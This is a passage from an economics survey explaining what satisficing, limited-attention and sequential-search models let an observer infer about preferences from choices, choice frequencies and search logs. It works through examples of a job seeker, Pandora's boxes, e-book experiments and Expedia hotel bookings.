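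Satisficing can also be optimal for reasons unrelated to search costs. Salant models the chooser as a simple machine and measures the complexity of a choice rule by the number of internal states the machine needs to carry it out. The rules that best trade off the value of the chosen option against this complexity are satisficing procedures in which the search history affects the choice. An observer who assumed that search costs determined the agent's threshold for "good enough" would misread the agent, even though it was optimising.

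### What a satisficing choice reveals

When Pandora's boxes all have the same reservation value z, every prize worth more than z has an effective value of z. These prizes tie for the highest effective value, so she takes whichever she finds first. For example, if prizes worth 81 and 99 both exceed z, she takes the 81 if she opens its box first.

If Maria takes job B, and the observer knows only that she satisfices and that A, B and C were open to her, then either B reached her aspiration level or none of the jobs did. In the first case, A could be better or worse than B. In the second, B is the best of the three. The observer can't rank B above A without knowing something about her aspiration level or about what she read.

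The problem is worse when options differ in several respects. Simon suggests that someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige may set a separate level for each and accept a job that meets them all. Suppose Maria wants at least £30,000 a year and a commute of no more than 40 minutes. She turns down a job paying £60,000 with a 45-minute commute, and accepts one paying £31,000 with a 35-minute commute. An observer who assumes that she adds up the merits of each job will conclude that ten minutes of travel matter more to her than £29,000.

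She may not think that. According to Simon, people generally don't have a set of weights for trading one aspect of an option against another. If he is right, Maria does have separate levels for salary and travel, but there is no single number for each job that an observer could recover. Or she may be able to make the trade-off sensibly if she stops to think, and use separate levels only to save time, which would lead to the same choices.

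### Choosing from lists

An observer who knows the search order can learn more. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) treats the same options in a different order as a different choice problem. Its satisficer takes the first item that is good enough. If there isn't one, she takes the last item, whereas in Aguiar and colleagues' model she goes back to the best one.

Rubinstein and Salant study when choices from lists still follow a ranking. Their condition, *partition independence*, requires that if we cut a list in two, let the agent choose from each part, and then let her choose between the two winners, she ends up with the item she would have chosen from the whole list. They prove that an agent meets this condition exactly when she has a ranking, possibly with ties, takes the highest-ranked item on the list, and, for each group of tied items, either always takes the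 first or always takes the last. Their satisficer has two such groups, the satisfactory items and the unsatisfactory ones. She takes the first satisfactory item, or the last item on the list if none is satisfactory.

The ranking is unique, and an observer can find it by offering items in pairs, in both orders. If Maria takes the same job both times, she ranks it higher. If she takes whichever comes first, both jobs are good enough for her, and if she takes whichever comes last, neither is. If she falls back on the best job instead of the last when neither is good enough, she takes the better one in either order, so the observer can rank those too. But if job A is worth 10 to her, job B is worth 8, and her level is 7, she takes whichever comes first, and the procedure treats the two jobs as tied.

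Partition independence can fail if the aspiration level changes during the search, as Simon thought it often would. Suppose Maria starts with a level of 9 and lowers it to 7 after her first disappointment. If she sees job B and then job A, she rejects B and takes A. If she sees C first, then B and A, she rejects C, lowers her level and takes B. Adding a job she doesn't want switches her choice from A to B. An observer who assumed a fixed level could not explain both choices, because the first implies that B isn't good enough for her and the second implies that it is.

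### When the observer doesn't see the order

Usually the observer doesn't know the search order, and Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict it. A serious objection is that if the order can be anything, satisficing is compatible with any choices. Caplin and Dean (2008) point out in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data* that if someone takes x over y on one occasion and y over x on another, she may not have known about x the second time.

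Aguiar and colleagues prove that a satisficing model can perfectly fit any data on how often people choose each option from each choice set, whatever the options are worth. The fit is perfect if we assume that every option is good enough and that each comes first in the search exactly as often as people choose it.

One reply is to assume that the agent always searches in the same order. Her choices must then be consistent, so she can't, for example, choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But as Dean notes, utility maximisation makes the same prediction. A satisficer with a fixed order always takes the earliest option that is good enough, so she behaves as if she liked earlier options better.

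Aguiar and colleagues instead let the order vary at random, with the restriction that in every choice set each option has some chance of coming first. They also assume that no two options have exactly the same value. Any option that is good enough will now be chosen at least sometimes from every set that contains it. An option that isn't good enough will never be chosen when a satisfactory one is available. The data must therefore pass two tests:

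- Choices may vary only among options that people choose at least sometimes whenever they are available.
- If we call an option preferred when people sometimes choose it and never choose the alternative, these preferences must not run in a circle, even through a chain of other options.

For example, suppose people choose B half the time when the options are B and C, but always choose A when A is available. This pattern fails the first test. If B's value is above the aspiration level, satisficers would sometimes find B before A and take it. If B's value is below that level, they would make the same choice between B and C every time.

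When the data pass both tests and cover every choice set (all the pairs and triples are enough), the observer can recover which options are good enough, how the agent ranks the options that are not, and how likely the agent is to find each satisfactory option before the other satisfactory ones. The observer can't recover how the agent ranks the satisfactory options. Suppose Maria's level is 7 and job D is worth 3. The observer will learn that she prefers C to D, which are both below her level, but not whether she prefers A or B.

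An observer may even infer the reverse of Maria's preference from the frequencies. In a numerical example from the paper, one satisfactory option comes before another in five searches out of eight. If B comes before A that often, Maria will take B five times out of eight, and an observer using the logit model will conclude that she likes B better, even if she prefers A.

Aguiar and colleagues also show that the same data fit an agent who examines everything, is indifferent among the best options, and picks one of them at random. If Maria takes whichever job she finds first, an assistant would get her a better one by showing her both adverts side by side, but this would not help if she is indifferent between A and B.

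The restriction on search orders is plausible in some settings. A website that shuffles its adverts comes close to guaranteeing it, provided that people read from the top. But the tests cannot reject the model if people sometimes choose every option from every set, because the model then fits with every option counted as good enough. This may happen often in large markets, where somebody will buy almost anything.

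A stronger assumption is that the probability of each search order doesn't depend on which options are available. For instance, shoppers may tend to look first at a book with a bright pink cover, whatever else is on the shelf. Adding an option then can't make another more popular, and it can't take more from another option's share when the set is larger. If adding C to A and B lowers the share choosing A by one percentage point, adding C to A, B and D can't lower it by two. Data that pass these tests also fit a *random utility* model, in which people examine every option and take the best, with tastes that vary from one occasion to the next. The logit model is a special case.

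If we keep this stronger assumption but allow some options never to come first, satisficing and random utility models fit exactly the same data. We can turn any random utility model into a satisficing model by treating each preference ranking as a search order and assuming that every option is good enough. Changing search orders can therefore explain the same choice frequencies as changing tastes, without implying anything about which options people like more.

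Some evidence suggests that the distribution of orders isn't fixed. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 people to imagine editing a law journal and having time to read three of seven numbered papers. About 39% chose papers 1, 2 and 3, and another 19% chose 1, 4 and 7, the first, middle and last. Only 14% of all participants chose paper 5. If the list had nine papers, paper 5 would be in the middle, and more people would probably read it. Adding options could therefore make an existing option more popular.

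*Adaptive stochastic search* (Aguiar and Kimya, 2019) allows for such reversals by letting the aspiration level depend on the choice set, while the search order remains random. The model accommodates the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option draws people towards a similar but better one, and the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when it becomes the middle of a range. It is closer to Simon's idea of a level that adjusts to circumstances. However, it is more general than the random utility model, so it fits a wider range of choices and an observer can rule out less with it.

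## What final choices alone reveal about preferences

Shops and booking sites usually know what people chose and what else was on offer, but they less often know what people looked at first. Suppose the observer has only a list of choice sets and the option the agent chose from each.

When an agent's choice set is S, she takes the option she likes best in her consideration set Γ(S), the options in S that she considers. If Γ(S) can be any nonempty subset of S, any choices are consistent with any ranking of the options, because she may have ignored everything she didn't take.

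Dean (2022) describes two remedies in the lecture slides *Bounded Rationality I*: restrict how consideration sets form, or collect richer data. Economists have proposed several restrictions, which differ in how well they suit an agent whose search depends on effort.

### When removing an option changes the choice

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that an option the agent ignores has no effect on what else she considers. Formally,

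Γ(S without y) = Γ(S) whenever y is not in Γ(S).

A consideration set is an *attention filter* if removing an option the agent ignored leaves the set unchanged. Suppose the agent takes x from S, but takes something else when y is removed. If she had ignored y, removing it would not have changed her consideration set, and she would have taken x again. So she must have considered y, and since she took x, she prefers x to y.

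For example, suppose a site lists Maria's three jobs in the order B, C, A, two adverts to a page, and she reads only the first page. When an employer withdraws an advert, the later ones move up.

| Jobs open to Maria | Adverts on the first page | Job she takes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C | B |
| A, B | B, A | A |
| B, C | B, C | B |
| A, C | C, A | A |

The observer sees only the first and last columns. Under standard revealed preference, Maria's choices are contradictory, because she takes B over A in the first row and A over B in the second. They are consistent under an attention filter. Removing C changes her choice from B to A, so she considered C and prefers B to it. The observer learns nothing else about her preferences, so A could be her favourite job, which it is, or her least favourite.

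The model also makes the testable prediction that preferences inferred in this way, including those inferred through chains of other options, do not form a cycle. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices from every possible set fit the model exactly when they pass this test. The test is weak when there are few options. With only three, a choice can change only when one option is removed from the full set, so every inference ranks the same option higher and no cycle can form.

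Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for people without any model of how they choose. It ranks x above y if people sometimes choose x when y is available and never choose y when x is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues object that the criterion makes sense only if people consider every available option, and give an example in which it reverses the agent's true ranking of two options.

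### Tests on incomplete data

The proof assumes that the observer has seen a choice from every possible set. Real data are never like this. Ten options form 1,013 sets of two or more, and 15 options form 32,752. The obvious way to test a model on fewer sets is to look for a preference and consideration sets that explain the choices in the data. de Clippel and Rozen (2012), in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, show that this can go wrong. In their example, an agent chooses from six sets made up of five options:

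| Choice set | Option taken |
|---|---|
| a, d | d |
| d, e | e |
| a, c, d | a |
| b, d, e | d |
| a, b, c | c |
| b, c, d | b |

The ranking a, c, d, b, e explains all six choices if, in each set, the agent considers only the option she chooses and those she ranks below it. These consideration sets never violate the attention-filter condition in the data, so the choices seem consistent with the model.

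But no agent with an attention filter could have made these six choices, because they imply two different choices from b and c alone. Removing c from the third set changes her choice from a to d, so she prefers a to c. She must therefore have overlooked a when she took c from a, b and c. Removing a wouldn't change that choice, so she would also take c from b and c. Removing b from the fourth set changes her choice from d to e, so she prefers d to b. She must therefore have overlooked d when she took b from b, c and d, and by the same reasoning she would take b from b and c.

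With limited attention, what the agent ignored in one set of options restricts what she can consider in another, including sets the observer never sees. An observer who checks only the sets in the data may therefore accept a false model of the agent and infer preferences from it. Standard rational choice doesn't have this problem, because a ranking that explains the observed choices also determines a choice from every other set.

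### Why costly search looks like full information

Effort-dependent search usually satisfies the attention-filter condition. Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that if an agent decides what to examine by weighing costs against expected benefits, losing an option she would have ignored gives her no reason to change her plan. The same is true of Pandora, who examines options one at a time. Removing a box she would have left closed doesn't change the order in which she opens the others or the point at which she stops.

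The exception is when the choice set affects Maria's beliefs or costs. Suppose she skips an advert on the first page because of its title. If the employer withdraws it, an advert from the second page moves up and becomes easier to read, so she may now read that one.

Even where the condition holds for Pandora, it doesn't help the observer. Armstrong's proof showed that she ends up with the option that has the highest effective value, which is the smaller of its value and its reservation value. If her values, beliefs and costs stay the same, removing an option she didn't take can't change which option has the highest effective value, so her choices never reverse. Dean points out that without reversals, the attention-filter model reveals nothing about preferences.

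Give Maria's jobs these reservation values:

| Job | Value | Reservation value | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 |

She takes B whenever it is available, because she reads B's advert first and then doesn't read A's. She takes A when the choice is between A and C. A woman who knew everything about all three jobs and liked B best, then A, then C would make the same choices. Even if the observer adds more jobs and choice sets, the two women will always choose the same way as long as the effective values stay fixed.

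Combining final choices from many people doesn't separate their values from their search costs. Even if people differ in both, each takes the option with the highest effective value. The share of people choosing each option therefore fits a random utility model, in which everyone is fully informed and tastes vary.

Most applied economists assume that consumers are fully informed. In *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2025) counted 350 articles in five leading economics journals since 2015 that estimate models of choice between distinct options, and 315 of them make this assumption.

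Removing options does not let the observer separate value from effective value, because that requires changing one without changing the other by the same amount.

### Knowing where the search began

Sometimes the observer knows which option the agent looked at first, such as her current job or an item in an advertisement. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2013), in *Choice by iterative search*, study an agent who starts from a known option and lets what she has seen guide where she looks next. When she stops, she takes the best option she has considered.

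If nothing restricts where she looks, the only inference is that she prefers the option she takes to the one she started from, since she certainly considered both. The observer learns much more if her next step depends only on the best option she has found so far. This is roughly how people use a shopping site that suggests alternatives on each product's page. Write N(b) for the options suggested on the page for b. If the agent has considered the options in H, and b is the best of them, she goes on to consider

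H together with the options in N(b) that are available.

She stops when the page for her current favourite suggests nothing better. Three patterns then reveal that she prefers x to y:

- She starts from y and takes x.
- She takes x when y is available, but from the same start takes something else when y is not.
- She takes x when y is available, although from the same start she would take y if the starting option and y were the only ones.

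Suppose the page for job C suggests B, and the page for B suggests A. Maria starts from C each time:

| Jobs open to Maria | Job she takes |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C | C |
| B, C | B |

She leaves C for A and for B, so she prefers both to C. Removing B changes her choice from A to C, so she prefers A to B. The observer now knows her whole ranking, whereas under an attention filter the observer could infer only that she prefers A to B. The observer can also work out her route. She prefers A to C but stays with C when B is missing, so the page for C can't have led her to A. She must have gone from C to B and then to A. Masatlioglu and Nakajima prove that choices determine the route in this way for every choice set and starting point.

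The method can work even if the observer doesn't know where each search began, provided that every option is sometimes the starting point. Given a choice between A and C, Maria would sometimes take A and sometimes C. Between A and B she would always take A, and between B and C she would always take B. The observer can therefore rank A above B and B above C.

A person browsing suggestions sees all of those on a page before she moves on, but Pandora incurs a search cost for each one she examines and may stop before she has seen them all. The first pattern is still reliable for her, because she never gives up the job she has for a worse one, but the third can mislead. Suppose Maria already has job C, and A and B have the reservation values in the earlier table. If only A is available, she reads its advert and takes it. If B is available too, she reads B's advert first, finds a job worth 8, and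 stops. An observer using the third pattern would wrongly conclude that she prefers B to A. The browsing model therefore suits a site where people can compare suggestions at a glance better than one where examining each of them takes effort.

### Consideration by chance

Another approach treats attention as random. In a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, which Dean summarises, the agent has a fixed ranking and notices each option a with its own probability γ(a), independently of the others. She always notices a default option, such as keeping her present job. She takes a if she notices it and notices nothing better, so the probability that she takes a from S is

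p(a, S) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every b in S that she prefers to a.

Suppose Maria notices A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.5. The formula gives:

| Jobs open to Maria | Takes A | Takes B | Takes C | Keeps her present job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B, C | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, C | 0.30 | – | 0.35 | 0.35 |
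| A, B | 0.30 | 0.42 | – | 0.28 |

Removing an option raises the choice probabilities of only the options she likes less. Removing A raises B's probability from 0.42 to 0.60, so she prefers A to B, while removing B leaves A's probability unchanged. The size of the rise also shows how often she notices A. The ratio 0.42/0.60 is 0.7, which equals 1 − γ(A), so she notices A with probability 0.3. An observer using the logit model would see that she takes B more often than A and wrongly conclude that she prefers B.

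Choice data fit the model if and only if they pass two tests. First, if removing A makes B more likely to be chosen, removing B must leave A's probability of being chosen unchanged. Second, removing a given option must multiply another option's probability by the same factor in every choice set.

The formula assumes that the chance of examining an option does not depend on what else is available. Effort-dependent search violates this assumption, because Pandora opens a second box only if the first one disappoints her. Dean finds the assumption odd even for ordinary attention. The tests may not detect the violation.

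In the earlier example of three boxes, Pandora takes the prize of 10 with probability 0.5, the prize of 7 with probability 0.4 and the prize of 20 with probability 0.01. Now imagine someone who likes the first box best and the third least, and who notices them with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. According to the formula, she takes them with probabilities

0.5, then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01.

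The match is exact, and it remains exact if we remove any of the boxes. Pandora's choices would pass both tests, yet the observer would conclude that she likes the box with the prize of 20 least. The observer has recovered the order of the reservation values, and the supposed attention probabilities are the chances that each box contains a prize.

Dean also describes a more flexible model by Matias Cattaneo and colleagues. It assumes only that adding an option can't make the agent more likely to consider exactly the same set as before. If adding y makes the agent choose x more often, the agent must prefer x to y. The model allows for many kinds of search, including Pandora's. But adding a box never makes her more likely to choose one of the others, so the observer again can't infer her preferences this way.

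### Attributes that people see only after searching

Instead of removing whole options, an observer can study how choices respond to prices and other measurable attributes. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassi do this, in work that Dean also summarises, for a default good 0 and an alternative good 1. If people always consider both goods, and spending power plays no role, then raising the price of good 0 by a dollar pushes as many people towards good 1 as the reverse change pushes towards good 0. Suppose instead that people look at good 1 with a probability μ that depends on the default's price p₀. Then, writing s₀ and s₁ for the shares of people who choose each good,

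∂s₁/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p₁ = s₁ × ∂(log μ)/∂p₀.

The gap between the two effects shows how attention changes with the default's price. But there is no gap if Pandora can see both prices before she searches, because a visible price lowers an option's effective value dollar for dollar, just as it lowers the option's value to a fully informed person.

An attribute that people see only after searching is more informative. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the visible part of a product's value counts in full towards its effective value, while the hidden part counts only up to a cap. Abaluck and colleagues use the different effects of visible and hidden attributes to recover how much people care about the hidden one. Let xⱼ be a visible attribute of option j and hⱼ a hidden one. They assume that:

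- The value of option j to person i is αxⱼ + βhⱼ + εᵢⱼ, where εᵢⱼ is her personal taste for the option. The weights α and β are the same for everybody, and both attributes vary continuously and independently of personal tastes.
- Before searching, she knows xⱼ and εᵢⱼ for every option. Examining an option reveals hⱼ completely and nothing else. The researcher observes xⱼ and hⱼ, but not εᵢⱼ.
- She examines options in descending order of expected value.
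- Whether she examines an option depends only on what she can already see of it and on the value of the best option she has found. The better that option is, the less willing she is to continue.
- She takes the best option she has examined.

She may use the visible attribute to guess the hidden one, for example by expecting expensive hotels to be well located. In the main result, her guess is linear in the visible attribute, and the researcher knows how strong the link is. To keep the derivation simple, suppose that she expects the same h from every option and that β is positive. Let option 1 be the option with the highest hidden attribute.

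Anyone who examines option 1 ends up with the best option available to her. Suppose she left a better option j unexamined. Option 1 has the higher hidden attribute, so j could be better only because of what she could see. Then j had the higher expected value, so she would have examined it before option 1.

A change in h₁ affects only people who examine option 1, and these people choose as if they were fully informed. The researcher can therefore use responses to h₁ to isolate their choices without knowing who they are.

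With two options, let V₁ and V₂ be their values to a person and E₁ and E₂ their expected values before search. Let T be the event that she would leave option 1 unexamined if she already had option 2. She takes option 1 whenever it is better, unless she examines option 2 first and stops there. The probability that she takes option 1 is therefore

s₁ = P(V₁ > V₂) − P(V₁ > V₂ and E₂ > E₁ and T).

Because option 1 has the higher hidden attribute, E₁ > E₂ implies V₁ > V₂. The last probability is therefore equal to

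P(V₁ > V₂ and T) − P(E₁ > E₂ and T).

The term with E₁ > E₂ doesn't depend on h₁, so it disappears when we differentiate by h₁. In the terms that remain, x₂ and h₂ matter only through V₂, where their weights are α and β. If we now differentiate by h₂ we get a factor of β, and if we differentiate by x₂ we get a factor of α. Everything else is the same, so

(∂²s₁/∂h₁∂h₂) / (∂²s₁/∂h₁∂x₂) = β/α.

The choice probabilities must be twice differentiable, and the denominator must not be zero. Abaluck and colleagues extend the proof to any number of options.

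For example, suppose people care equally about a job's visible pay and its hidden hours, so α = β = 1. Forty per cent of them read both adverts, and the rest read only the more promising one. If F is the distribution of differences in personal taste, then

s₁ = 0.4 F(x₁ − x₂ + h₁ − h₂) + 0.6 F(x₁ − x₂).

When the two jobs have equal hours, choices respond to hours only 0.4 times as strongly as to pay. An observer who assumes full information will conclude that people care less than half as much about hours as about pay. The cross-derivatives avoid this mistake because differentiating by h₁ removes the 60% who read one advert. Among the others, h₂ and x₂ have the same effect, so the ratio of the cross-derivatives is 1.

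### Which kinds of search the method allows

Pandora satisfies these conditions if every option has the same search cost and the hidden part has the same distribution for all of them. An option's reservation value is then its expected value plus a constant, so she searches in the required order. This search cost can differ from person to person. Satisficers who start with the most promising option also satisfy the conditions, as do people who look only one step ahead.

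The method therefore allows effort to vary by person but not by option. If some adverts are harder to find than others, or some jobs are more uncertain, people may not start with the option with the highest expected value. Weitzman's research department violates the condition because it should develop the riskier technology first. With further assumptions, Abaluck and colleagues can allow for an option's position on a page if the researcher observes it and knows which way it affects search.

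Even here, Pandora chooses like a fully informed person who stops caring about the hidden attribute above some personal cap. Maria's choices could mean that she finds it tiring to read on, or that shorter hours are of no use to her beyond a certain point. The method rules out the second explanation by assuming that each unit of the hidden attribute is worth the same to everyone, however much of it an option has. This assumption about values is often plausible, but the choices themselves don't establish it.

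### Books and hotels

Abaluck and colleagues tested the method in an experiment with 196 participants, who each made 20 choices from sets of three e-books. Prices were random whole-dollar amounts from $11 to $15, and each book had a random discount of up to $10. In five choices, participants could see all the discounts. In the other 15, they had to pay between $0.10 and $0.50 to reveal each one, and they could only choose a book whose discount they had revealed. They could search in any order, and on average they revealed 1.5 discounts per choice.

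A dollar off is worth a dollar whether it comes from the price or the discount, so the two should have equal weight. The estimated weight on discounts relative to prices was:

| Data and method | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| Visible discounts, standard logit | 1.094 |
| Hidden discounts, standard logit | 0.665 |
| Hidden discounts, cross-derivatives | 1.185 |

The confidence interval for the last estimate includes 1 and 1.094 but excludes 0.665. Using only the choices with hidden discounts, the method predicted that full information would increase the average discount people obtained by $0.71. The actual increase was $0.64.

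This is good evidence that the method can recover values when the researcher doesn't control how people search, but the estimate is sensitive to how the derivatives are combined. The researchers divided one average by another, following code they had registered before the experiment. Averaging the individual ratios instead gives 0.73, close to the biased logit figure, though that procedure tended to be inaccurate in their simulations when samples were of limited size.

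The researchers also applied the method to hotel bookings by 54,648 Expedia users in 2012 and 2013. The search results showed each hotel's price, stars and review score, but users had to click on the hotel or a map to judge its location. The researchers treated each of the four attributes in turn as possibly hidden, and location was the only one for which the standard estimate was clearly too low. They estimate that showing everyone the location scores would be worth $2.20 per booking, or 1.6% of the average price. Unlike the experiment, the Expedia data include no fully informed choices, so the estimated weight can't be checked against them. The results confirm that the method can detect which attribute is hidden, but this is a less demanding test than checking the weight itself.

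To estimate the ratio, the method needs at least six choice sets that differ in specific ways, compared with three under full information, and in practice it needs many more. The estimates also become very imprecise if the hidden attribute has little effect on choices.

Differences between people are a more serious limitation. The main result assumes everyone gives the hidden attribute the same weight. Abaluck and colleagues can relax this assumption, but people must still agree on whether the attribute is good or bad, and estimating how much their weights differ requires either stronger assumptions or very large datasets. To learn how much Maria herself cares about hours, an observer would need to see many of her choices or have a reason to think her values are like other people's.

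## What records of the search add

An observer who sees only that Maria took job B can't tell whether she read the advert for A and turned it down or never saw it. A record of her search may show which happened. Shopping sites often log which pages each visitor opens, and experimenters can collect more detailed records.

### Choices that change during the search

In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) study *choice process data*, which record the option an agent would take at each moment before her final choice. Caplin and colleagues collected such data in an experiment by paying people according to what they had selected at a random moment. If Maria reads the adverts for C, B and A in that order and stops at A, her record is C, then B, then A.

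The basic model assumes that the agent always holds the best option she has found so far. Let Γ(S, t) be the options in the choice set S that she has examined by time t. This set can grow but never shrink. At every moment she holds

C(S, t) = the option in Γ(S, t) with the highest value.

Under the model, she can examine options in any order and stop at any point, so both Pandora and a satisficer fit it.

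If the agent gives up y for x, she has examined both, so x must be worth more to her. If she would be equally willing to take either at the same moment, they are worth the same. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, report that choice process data fit the model exactly when the preferences revealed in this way contain no cycle, apart from cycles made up entirely of ties. Any of these patterns would therefore rule the model out:

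- Choosing between x and y, she switches from x to y and then back to x.
- She switches from y to x when these are the only options, but from x to y when z is also available.
- She switches from y to x in one choice set, from z to y in another, and from x to z in a third.

Final choices alone could never rule it out. Unlike the attention-filter test, this one also works if the observer has records for only some choice sets, because what the agent examines in one set doesn't restrict what she examines in another.

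An agent who switches from one option to another has seen both, so the switch reveals which has the higher value, not just the higher effective value. But the observer learns nothing about options the agent never switches between. If Maria reads B's advert first and stops there, she never switches, so the observer doesn't wrongly rank B above A but also doesn't discover that A is better.

An unchanged selection is ambiguous even after a long search. Maria may have read ten more adverts and rejected them all, or she may have read none.

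### What a fixed stopping level adds

The observer can resolve some of this ambiguity by assuming that the agent is a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level. If she holds an option and later gives it up, it must be below that level, or she would have stopped when she found it. Caplin and Dean call such an option *non-terminal*. If she ends up with a non-terminal option in some other choice set, nothing in that set can have reached her level, so she must have examined all of it and taken the best. Every option she passed over is therefore worse than the one she took. Caplin and Dean call an option *indirectly non-terminal* if the observer can place it below her level by either inference.

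In general, if she finally chooses x when y was available, and at least one of them is indirectly non-terminal, she prefers x to y. If x is below her level, she examined the whole set and found y worse. If x reaches her level, y must be the one below it. The data fit the satisficing model exactly when these preferences, together with those revealed by switches, contain no cycle other than ties.

Suppose Maria's level is 7, and job D is again worth 3 to her. The observer records her selections in four choice sets:

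| Jobs open to Maria | Her selections | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| B, C | C, then B | She prefers B to C, and C is below her level |
| C, D | C | She read both adverts and prefers C to D |
| A, C | A | She prefers A to C |
| A, B | B | Nothing |

Without the assumption about stopping, only the first row would reveal a preference. The last row reveals nothing with or without it, because Maria stops at the first satisfactory job she finds and so never switches from one satisfactory job to another. Aguiar and colleagues' method, which uses choice frequencies, also can't reveal a preference between two satisfactory jobs.

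The inferences in the second and third rows also require her level to be the same in every choice set. The laboratory subjects described earlier set a higher level when there were more options. Such a person may find an option good enough in a set of two but not in a set of 20, so she may take it from the smaller set without looking at the other one.

### One search as a set of inequalities

In Weitzman's model, each option can have its own reservation value. To use the model, the observer needs a log of which options the agent examined, the order in which she examined them, and which one she took. We also assume the observer knows what she believed about each option before examining it.

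Ursu, Seiler and Honka (2023) show in *The Sequential Search Model* how to turn Pandora's rule into inequalities that a researcher can test against such a log. For example, Maria reads the advert for B, then the one for C, and then goes back and takes B without reading the advert for A. Let v be a job's value, z its reservation value, and v₀ the value of her present job.

| What Maria does | What it implies |
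|---|---|
| Reads B's advert first | z_B ≥ z_C, z_B ≥ z_A and z_B ≥ v₀ |
| Reads C's advert next | z_C ≥ z_A, z_C ≥ v_B and z_C ≥ v₀ |
| Stops without reading A's | The best of v₀, v_B and v_C is at least z_A |
| Takes B | v_B ≥ v_C and v_B ≥ v₀ |

These combine into a single chain:

z_B ≥ z_C ≥ v_B ≥ the largest of v₀, v_C and z_A.

The observer learns that Maria prefers B to both C and her present job. The chain includes A's reservation value but not its actual value. The reservation value reflects what Maria expected of A and how much effort it would have taken to read about it.

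If the observer knows Maria's beliefs, the chain also limits how much B can be worth. Suppose she thought that B was worth between 6 and 14, C between 5 and 13, and A between 3 and 11, with every value in each range equally likely. Each advert costs c to read. For a range that is 8 wide and ends at b, the equation for the reservation value becomes c = (b − z)²/16, so z = b − 4√c. The chain then gives

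13 − 4√c ≥ v_B ≥ 11 − 4√c.

B is worth between 7 and 9 if c is 1, and between 9 and 11 if c is 0.25. An observer who doesn't know c therefore can't tell whether Maria found a good job and reads adverts easily, or found a less good one and finds reading tiring. The log does show that c can't be more than about 3, because B is worth at least 6.

We can put an upper bound on B's value only because Maria kept searching after she found it. If she had instead taken C, the last job she examined, we could infer from the log only that C was good enough to stop at, which puts no upper bound on its value.

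### Separating preferences from search costs

Researchers who have logs from many people can separate values from costs by using different parts of the log for each. In the standard model that Ursu and colleagues describe, the value of option j to person i is

vᵢⱼ = xⱼβ − αpᵢⱼ + μᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

xⱼ stands for the option's measured attributes, pᵢⱼ is its price, and β and α are the weights that people give them. The last two terms, μᵢⱼ and εᵢⱼ, are personal tastes that the researcher can't see. The person knows the attributes, the price and μᵢⱼ before she searches, and she learns εᵢⱼ by examining the option. Without μᵢⱼ, everyone in the model who faced the same prices would search in the same order, which people don't do.

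Suppose first that the search cost c is the same for every option and every person. The reservation value is then

zᵢⱼ = xⱼβ − αpᵢⱼ + μᵢⱼ + g(c),

where g falls as the cost rises and depends otherwise only on the distribution of ε. Since g(c) is the same for every option, it has no effect on the order of search. The option that a person opens first is the one she would choose if she had to decide on the visible information alone. The researcher can therefore estimate β and α from people's first clicks, using the same methods that economists use for the choices of fully informed people. If lowering the price of an option makes people much more likely to open it first, they care a lot about price.

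Once the researcher knows these weights, the cost follows from how often people stop. For example, take people choosing between two options that look equally good to the researcher. They open the first for free and have no outside option. If μ and ε both follow a standard normal distribution, the model predicts:

| Cost of opening the second option | Share of people who stop after the first |
|---|---|
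| 0.08 | 52% |
| 0.40 | 80% |
| 1.08 | 96% |

The share of people who stop after the first option always rises with the search cost, so only one cost fits any given share. If 80% stop there, the cost must be 0.40.

Some options are often harder to examine than others, for example because they are further down a page. The order of search then reveals only the sum xⱼβ + g(cⱼ) for each option, since people may open an option late either because they expect little from it or because it is hard to reach. But the cost of examining an option no longer matters once someone has examined it. Suppose one option looks attractive but is hard to reach, another looks less attractive but is easy to reach, and people are equally likely to open either first. Those who open the attractive one will stop there more often, because it tends to be worth more to them. The researcher can use this difference to work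 out how much of each sum comes from preferences and how much from cost. An attribute such as advertising can therefore enter both, and the researcher can estimate its effect on each.

Search logs also show how much people differ. A final choice reveals only a person's favourite, but if search costs are equal, the order in which she searches the options reveals how she ranked them beforehand. Ursu and colleagues describe a study of hard drives by Ilya Morozov, in which people who looked at one solid-state drive were more likely to look at others. This suggests that some people particularly want solid-state drives, rather than everyone liking them moderately.

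### What the researcher has to assume about the benefit of search

These estimates depend on how much the hidden part of an option's value varies. Doubling everyone's values and search costs would leave their behaviour unchanged, so the researcher can choose the unit freely, usually by setting the standard deviation of μ to 1.

Many researchers also set the standard deviation of ε to 1. This affects the estimated search cost, because it fixes how much people stand to gain from searching. In the example with two options, a stopping rate of 80% implied a search cost of 0.40. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the same rate implies a cost of about 1.2. People who stop early may have high search costs, or they may think the remaining options are much like the ones they have seen. In principle, other patterns in the log could distinguish these explanations, but Ursu and colleagues report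 that in practice researchers often can't estimate both the search cost and the standard deviation.

As a result, a researcher who has fixed both standard deviations can't express search costs in money. Ursu and colleagues also advise against using such a model to predict what would happen if search became easier. The gain from seeing everything without search costs depends on how much the hidden parts vary, which the researcher has assumed rather than measured.

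The weights on attributes that people see before searching don't have this problem. A researcher can still estimate how much pay Maria would give up for a better job title, if the search results show both. But an assistant deciding whether to read more adverts for her would need to know how much the hidden parts matter to her.

Researchers can measure the benefit of search, instead of assuming it, in two ways. If they can observe the hidden part, such as a price, its distribution in the market shows how much it varies. The other way is to find a *cost shifter*, a variable that changes the cost of examining an option but not its value. Dan Yavorsky and colleagues used people's distance from car dealerships. A longer drive makes a car harder to examine, but they argue that it doesn't change the car's value.

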